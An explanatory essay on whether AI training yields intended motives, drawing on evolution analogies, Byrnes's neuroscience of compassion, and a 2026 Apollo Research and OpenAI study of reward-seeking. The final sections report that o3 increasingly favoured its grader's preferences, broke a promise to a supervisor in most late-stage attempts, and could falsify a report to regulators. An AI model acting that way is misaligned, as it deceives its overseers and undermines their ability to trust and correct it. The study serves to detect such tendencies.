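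A better reply is that our ancestors didn't want copies of their genes even before contraception existed. Selection responded only to how many descendants they left, so any mixture of motives that produced enough children would do. Gradient descent also responds to results. It can adjust every parameter, but it does so according to how well the outputs score, and a truthful model may give the same answers as one that has learned what its examiners like to read. Pope gives good reasons to doubt that an AI's motives will stray as far from its training as ours did from genetic fitness, but weaker reasons to expect that they will be the ones its developers intended.

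Upbringing is not an entirely comforting comparison. Parents who praise a boy for sharing his toys may teach him to be generous, or they may teach him to share only when they are in the room.

Other writers draw the analogy differently. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution, and human learning to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its instructions alone. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers to dog breeders, who choose which behaviour to reward. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Developers may have an advantage over parents, because a child's inborn rewards are fixed and some of them make cruelty feel good. But the essay concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners they liked better.

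Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but they think the difference makes AIs less likely to be kind. They argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that a genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying, so genes that made someone a real friend were a simple way to make her look like one. A network with billions of parameters, they say, has room for a vast number of ways to seem friendly. It can learn to do so without being friendly, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

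There is some justification for citing evolution as a warning but stressing its differences from training when others cite it for encouragement, though this may look like cherry-picking. The warning holds if some mismatch appears, whereas the encouragement holds only if one particular outcome happens again. But their argument about size is a conjecture. They grant that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions, and nobody has measured whether real friendliness is simple enough to benefit from it.

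### A possible circuit for compassion

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes reverse-engineering the inborn reactions behind human kindness as a step towards safe AI. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* makes a similar case for working out why we trust some people. Byrnes has in mind a future AI organised the way he thinks the brain is, with inborn reactions and rewards guiding the parts that learn from scratch.

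The main difficulty is that genes can't refer directly to what a person will learn. They can build a detector for heat on the skin, but not one for "Jun just told me that Xiu thinks I'm cute", because no neurons represent Jun or Xiu until the person has met them. Yet such news produces a strong feeling, and Byrnes suggests how the brain does this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (last revised May 2026).

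Suppose you notice a colleague called Zoe. Crude detectors in your brainstem respond to her face, voice or walk and switch on a signal that means roughly "another person". Your attention jumps to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from the state of your own body. Other circuits have learned from your own past which patterns of activity in the cortex go with pleasure and which with displeasure. At this moment the feelings represented in your cortex are the ones you associate with Zoe, so these circuits read out how she seems to feel. The inborn part of the brain can use that result without knowing anything about Zoe. In simplified form, Byrnes's circuit calculates

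reward = importance × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

If Zoe is a friend, friendliness is positive and you find her pleasure rewarding, which is compassion. If she is an enemy, friendliness is negative, and you find her pleasure unpleasant and her misery rewarding, which is spite. Importance depends on how much the encounter arouses you, so a boss's frown hurts more than a neighbour's.

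The evidence for Byrnes's account of social instincts is uneven. Nearly all animals have inborn behaviors specific to their own species, so they must have some way to detect its members. The locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem, can raise or lower arousal within half a second. Rats will free a trapped rat if they are friendly with it, but Byrnes admits that they might simply find its happy squeaks rewarding, without simulating its feelings. He doesn't know which neurons distinguish friends from enemies, and he guesses that the "another person" signal is in the hypothalamus. To find it, he suggests locating the brainstem's face detector and testing each group of neurons it connects to. He is confident about the inborn detectors and the learning circuits, but calls his specific examples of social instincts "oversimplified at best".

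Even if the circuit is real, engineers might not want all of it. They could perhaps omit the negative setting for enemies, which would also remove spite. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval comes from the same circuit as compassion, so it would be harder to remove. The circuit responds strongly to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you, so you learn to want them to feel pleased with you. He expects people whose circuit responds mostly at such moments to care more about being admired than about others' happiness. A chatbot deals with people almost only when they are addressing it, so one with this circuit might learn mainly to want their approval.

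### Does training teach a model to please its grader?

No one has built Byrnes's circuit into an AI, but some models already adapt their behaviour to whatever scores their work. In reinforcement learning, the scorer is often a program called a grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They explain that ordinary tests can't reveal this, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

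The researchers therefore gave the model false beliefs that set the grader against someone else. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about an imaginary world in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they compared the two:

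gap = log-odds of double quotes when only the grader prefers them − log-odds of double quotes when only users prefer them

The log-odds of an outcome with probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to include both preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's might assume that users wanted the same thing.

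Højmark and colleagues used 14 sets of coding tasks to test OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, at four stages of a single training run. They created conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. In conflicts without the grader, such as users against the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little, so later stages evidently weren't just more responsive to documents of any kind.

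The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of quotation marks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was then given a task it could complete only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

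| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, the later model kept its promise more often than the early one, so it hadn't simply become more dishonest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

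This evidence comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. The results may also not apply to models that have had safety training. There is some support from two other models, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

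The o3 results support the reply to Pope. Although gradient descent could adjust every parameter, the model still came to depend more on the grader's preferences than its developers would have wanted. The results also count against the claim, in the essay on selective breeding, that models learn behaviour suited to their training tasks and not a general pursuit of reward. Learning something new about the grader wouldn't change a model's fixed habit of using single quotes.

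Contraception is a poor parallel for this result because people came to want things that went along with genetic fitness without having any idea of fitness. The late-stage model had an idea of what was scoring it and often acted on that idea. The boy who shares his toys when his parents are watching is a closer match, but he also has inborn social feelings that may eventually make him generous. Nobody designed a counterpart to those feelings for o3, so the experiment can't show how a machine that had them would turn out.

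Nobody can test our ancestors' motives at each stage of evolution, but developers can test a model throughout its training. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap could be a sign that the grader has started to reward something the developers didn't intend.
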